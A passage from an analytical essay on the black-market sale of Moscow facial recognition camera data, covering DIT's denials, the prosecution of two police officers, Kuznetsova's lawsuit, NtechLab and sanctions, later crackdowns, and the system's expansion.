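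MBKh Media found no convictions in the court register, but the authorities may still have acted. The register would not show an investigation that had yet to reach court, and a conviction could be hard to recognise because prosecutors would probably have charged a seller with a general offence such as abuse of office. Even so, the risk to sellers in 2019 appears to have been low.

### DIT's denial that it sold footage

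In August 2020 the newspaper Kommersant reported that DIT's own contracts provided for paid access to camera data. One contract covered 4,000 cameras in hospitals. Its stated purposes included giving ECHD users access to information, "including on a paid basis", and broadcasting information openly on the internet, according to ForkLog's *Moscow authorities could stream data from city CCTV cameras to the public* (2020). Kommersant found the same purposes in other contracts and reported that at least 25,000 cameras were involved.

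DIT replied that the wording about broadcasting was standard and that it had no plans to show video from hospitals. Its press service told the state news agency TASS that the department did not offer commercial access to recordings and did not intend to. It also said that only authorised staff could use the ECHD.

Darbinyan, the Roskomsvoboda lawyer, accused DIT of "blatantly lying" and called its sanctioned access "an uncontrolled leaky system". But he was disputing DIT's claim that it controlled access, while DIT's denial to TASS was about official sales by the city. DIT could have been telling the truth about those sales while individual officials sold access privately. The contracts show that the city reserved the right to charge for data, which is not evidence that it ever did.

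Darbinyan's stronger point was that the contracts did not specify who could buy the data or for what purpose. He warned that fraudsters and stalkers might benefit. If the wording was standard, as DIT said, the same gap probably existed in many contracts.

### The case against two police officers

DIT said that illegal access was rare and that it passed reports on for investigation, but Bacchi quotes no figure to support this. The Moscow police and the Investigative Committee, Russia's main agency for serious crimes, could have said how many reports they had received, but neither replied to Bacchi's requests for comment.

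Moscow investigators had already opened a criminal case by the time Bacchi's article appeared in November 2020. Human Rights Watch reported that year that the case concerned the alleged sale of facial recognition data by two law enforcement officials, and was apparently opened in response to Kuznetsova's case and other incidents. Bacchi, relying on local media, describes the suspects as police officers under investigation for abuse of office and violation of privacy. Abuse of office is a natural charge for someone who misuses access that comes with the job, but not for a hacker.

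Both officers later pleaded guilty, but no verdict or sentence has come to light in Russian or English sources. Human Rights Watch's 2021 report on the system discusses Kuznetsova's lawsuit without mentioning the officers. Even a published judgment might contain little detail, because a guilty plea can allow a Russian court to skip examining the evidence. Other potential sellers could weigh a sentence against the 16,000 rubles that Kuznetsova paid for one search.

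The privacy charge against the officers was hard to reconcile with DIT's argument that its system held only images, because the charge implied that investigators considered a record of someone's movements to be private information. DIT could answer that the images became private information only when an officer searched them by face, but that would come close to accepting OVD-Info's objection.

### Kuznetsova's lawsuit

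Kuznetsova sued DIT on 16 September 2020. According to Bacchi, she and Roskomsvoboda wanted the authorities to pause facial recognition until there were clear rules, and to pay damages. According to the title of the court's decision, which Semivolos cites in full, Kuznetsova asked the court to declare the use of facial recognition unlawful, order the authorities not to use it and have her personal data deleted. She also wanted the authorities to adopt rules for using the technology and to compensate her for "moral harm", the Russian legal term for distress and other non-financial injury.

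She was therefore challenging the whole system, and the leak was her main evidence that it was unsafe. This made the case more important but probably harder to win, because a judge unwilling to stop a citywide police system might have been more open to a narrow claim that DIT had failed to protect her data.

At trial, her lawyers argued that her month of data exceeded the city's storage limit. This argument was useful because it did not require the court to decide whether facial recognition was lawful in general. The published accounts do not include DIT's answer.

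The Tverskoy District Court ruled on 4 December 2020, eleven weeks after Kuznetsova sued, and appears to have dismissed her claims. Semivolos does not state this outright, but she summarises a report by the Agora lawyers Gainutdinov and Koroteyev on three facial recognition cases. Two were Popova's, and the third, apparently Kuznetsova's, concerned a woman who had bought her own data on the black market. In all three, officials argued that personal data law did not apply to facial recognition, and the courts agreed. Having accepted that argument, the court would have had little basis for ordering DIT to delete Kuznetsova's data, and the city kept the system running.

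The courts also accepted that the cameras filmed open spaces, such as streets and the yards of apartment blocks, and did not target individual citizens. Officials cited a 2012 city government resolution on the ECHD as further authority for collecting the data. Semivolos's summary does not separate the reasoning in the three cases, so the Tverskoy court may not have relied on all of these points.

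The argument about open spaces is reasonable for a camera that records everyone who walks past, but much weaker in Kuznetsova's case, because someone had searched a month of images for her face. Even if the city was allowed to collect the footage, it may not have protected it properly. A better defence would have been that DIT was not responsible for crimes committed by police officers, who worked for another agency. It is not known whether DIT made this argument.

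Semivolos at one point misleadingly presents the case as a rare example of camera data being "legally reclaimable". Kuznetsova obtained her data from the seller, not through the court. The available sources give no sign that she appealed.

### NtechLab's silence, the sanctions and the founders' exit

No statement by NtechLab about either purchase or the leaks in general has come to light. The closest is a 2023 remark to Reuters, quoted in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression*, that its software "is independently managed by the customer". Reuters was reporting that year on how the police used facial recognition to detain protesters, so the remark does not show how the company responded to the leaks. NtechLab also said that the Moscow metro no longer used its software, but would not comment on the rest of the city's system.

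The remark's division of responsibility is plausible, since the city ran the ECHD and officials held the logins. A software company can still make abuse harder, for example by requiring a case number before each search. But it is uncertain whether NtechLab designed the search program the sellers used, so its share of responsibility for the leaks is hard to judge.

In July 2023 the European Union sanctioned NtechLab and Tevian, another supplier to the Moscow system, for contributing to the repression and detention of protesters. The sanctions were a response to how the state used the software, not to the black market. They bar people and companies in the EU from providing services to the two firms or receiving payments from them. The Russian arm of the technology company Yandex confirmed in early 2024 that it was still working with NtechLab, which had used a Yandex-owned platform to hire online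 workers to label pictures for training its software.

NtechLab's founders, Artem Kukharenko and Alexander Kabakov, had already left the company. The Insider's *Founders of facial recognition software developer NtechLab resign* reports, citing Reuters, that the two had wanted NtechLab to leave Russia and move all its employees abroad. Kukharenko said most shareholders supported the managers, who wanted to stay. One founder left Russia in December 2021 and the other in March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

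NtechLab's founders said they had begun to discuss winding down the company's Russian projects after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020. Kuznetsova filed her lawsuit shortly afterwards, but the leaks are not among the reasons the founders gave. NtechLab disputed their account of the decision to stay, saying that the board had decided unanimously and that nobody, including the founders, had used a veto. The founders said there had never been a vote.

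Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation put both men on its list of "corrupt figures and warmongers" in 2022 and removed them after they condemned the invasion. It later put them back on the list, saying that their repentance had not been public enough and that the information they provided did not make up for their part in building a police state.

### Was the trade curbed?

The authorities did act against other parts of the probiv trade. In 2023 the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the Interior Ministry's internal security division investigated police departments in central Moscow. According to Meduza's *FSB investigates Moscow police for selling law-enforcement data on dark web*, officers allegedly sold confidential data about law enforcement staff, including to Ukrainian buyers. The news outlet Baza reported that investigators had answered advertisements and received the data they requested,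 much as Kaganskikh and Kuznetsova had done. It also reported that several people had been arrested and two senior officers had resigned.

The reports on this inquiry do not mention camera data. The business newspaper RBC reported that logins and passwords might have been compromised, but did not link them to the ECHD. The FSB also had a particular reason to intervene, because the alleged sales exposed state personnel to buyers from a country Russia was at war with. Its action is therefore weak evidence of how the authorities would treat the sale of data on an ordinary Muscovite's movements.

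Since December 2024, Article 272.1 of Russia's Criminal Code has made it a separate offence to illegally collect, store, use or pass on computer data that contains personal information. The penalties are higher for biometric data and for people who exploit an official position. On paper, this covers a police officer who sells face searches, but a defendant could argue, as DIT did, that street-camera images are not personal data, or at least not biometric data. The 2020 charges of abuse of office and violation of privacy were not open to this argument, because neither offence depends on the definition in the personal data law.

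In June 2026 the Interior Ministry shut down five websites that sold passport details, bank account information and other data, the television channel Moskva 24 reported. In July Moskva 24 reported five criminal cases against data-selling sites, probably the same five, and said investigators were still gathering evidence. In September the ministry stopped a Telegram channel that, according to Moskva 24, gave access to databases belonging to telephone companies, lenders and government bodies.

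None of these reports mentions cameras or face searches. "Government bodies" could include DIT or the police, but there is no evidence that the channel offered ECHD data. The 2020 case against the two officers is therefore the only one of these actions known to have involved Moscow's camera data.

The later cases could still have reduced the camera trade indirectly, by closing places where sellers advertised or by frightening insiders. But closing a website doesn't remove an insider's access, and a seller who needs only a Telegram account can start again quickly. Determining whether the cases reduced the trade would require comparable figures on advertisements and prices over several years.

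### Expansion and the critics' demands

On 25 September 2020, nine days after Kuznetsova sued, Kommersant reported plans to install facial recognition cameras in ten pilot cities across Russia. Human Rights Watch added that Moscow intended to put them in trams and in a quarter of its underground trains. In August 2021, the city invited bids for an upgrade that would let police track people who often accompanied a target, and filter searches by gender, age or race. The city also planned to recognise people by their height, build and clothing when their faces were hidden.

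DIT said the upgrade would make residents safer and improve data protection, but Human Rights Watch's account does not explain how the upgrade would protect data. The new search tools would increase the harm from any future leak, since a corrupt officer could sell information about a person's companions as well as their movements.

Officials still strongly supported the system in 2026. In November, President Putin said facial recognition in Moscow had helped reduce crime, and Sobyanin called the cameras and recognition system fundamental to the city's safety, according to Moskva 24. The system may well have helped police find wanted people, but it would be harder to show that it reduced crime, because crime can fall for many other reasons.

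Roskomsvoboda's petition, *Campaign against facial recognition*, demands public oversight of access to the data, higher penalties for leaks and a moratorium on using the technology on people who have neither committed an offence nor given consent. The moratorium would affect far more than its wording suggests, because a camera has to scan every passer-by to find one wanted person. Human Rights Watch went further in 2020 and called for a nationwide suspension while the authorities assessed whether facial recognition could ever be compatible with human rights. Of Roskomsvoboda's three demands, the state has met only the one for higher penalties.

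Human Rights Watch also wanted verifiable statistics on the system's performance. In October 2020 Sergey Mezhuyev told Roskomsvoboda that police had detained, searched and fingerprinted him in the metro after a false match, which he said came from comparing his face with a rough sketch of a suspect. The next month a security officer at a shopping mall stopped Anton Leushin because facial recognition had supposedly identified him as a thief. Leushin said police questioned him for six hours before he could prove his alibi. Neither case necessarily involved DIT's cameras, but without published error rates the public cannot tell how common such mistakes are.

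Public opinion put little pressure on the authorities to change course. In August 2020 the Levada Centre, an independent Russian pollster, found that about half of Muscovites approved of facial recognition, saying it helped to fight crime. In a September survey only 7 per cent expressed concern about civil rights and democratic freedom. Bacchi treats this as a sign that few people shared the critics' worries, but the figure is about civil rights in general. Someone who cares little about politics could still object to a stranger buying their home address.

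The August result is more relevant, although people can approve of police use and still want stricter controls. Darbinyan himself said that the technology could be useful and that "we are not Luddites". Popova's petition for a nationwide ban had gathered more than 100,000 signatures by November 2020, which shows organised opposition but not how widespread it was. As Bacchi reports them, neither poll covered people's views on the leaks.
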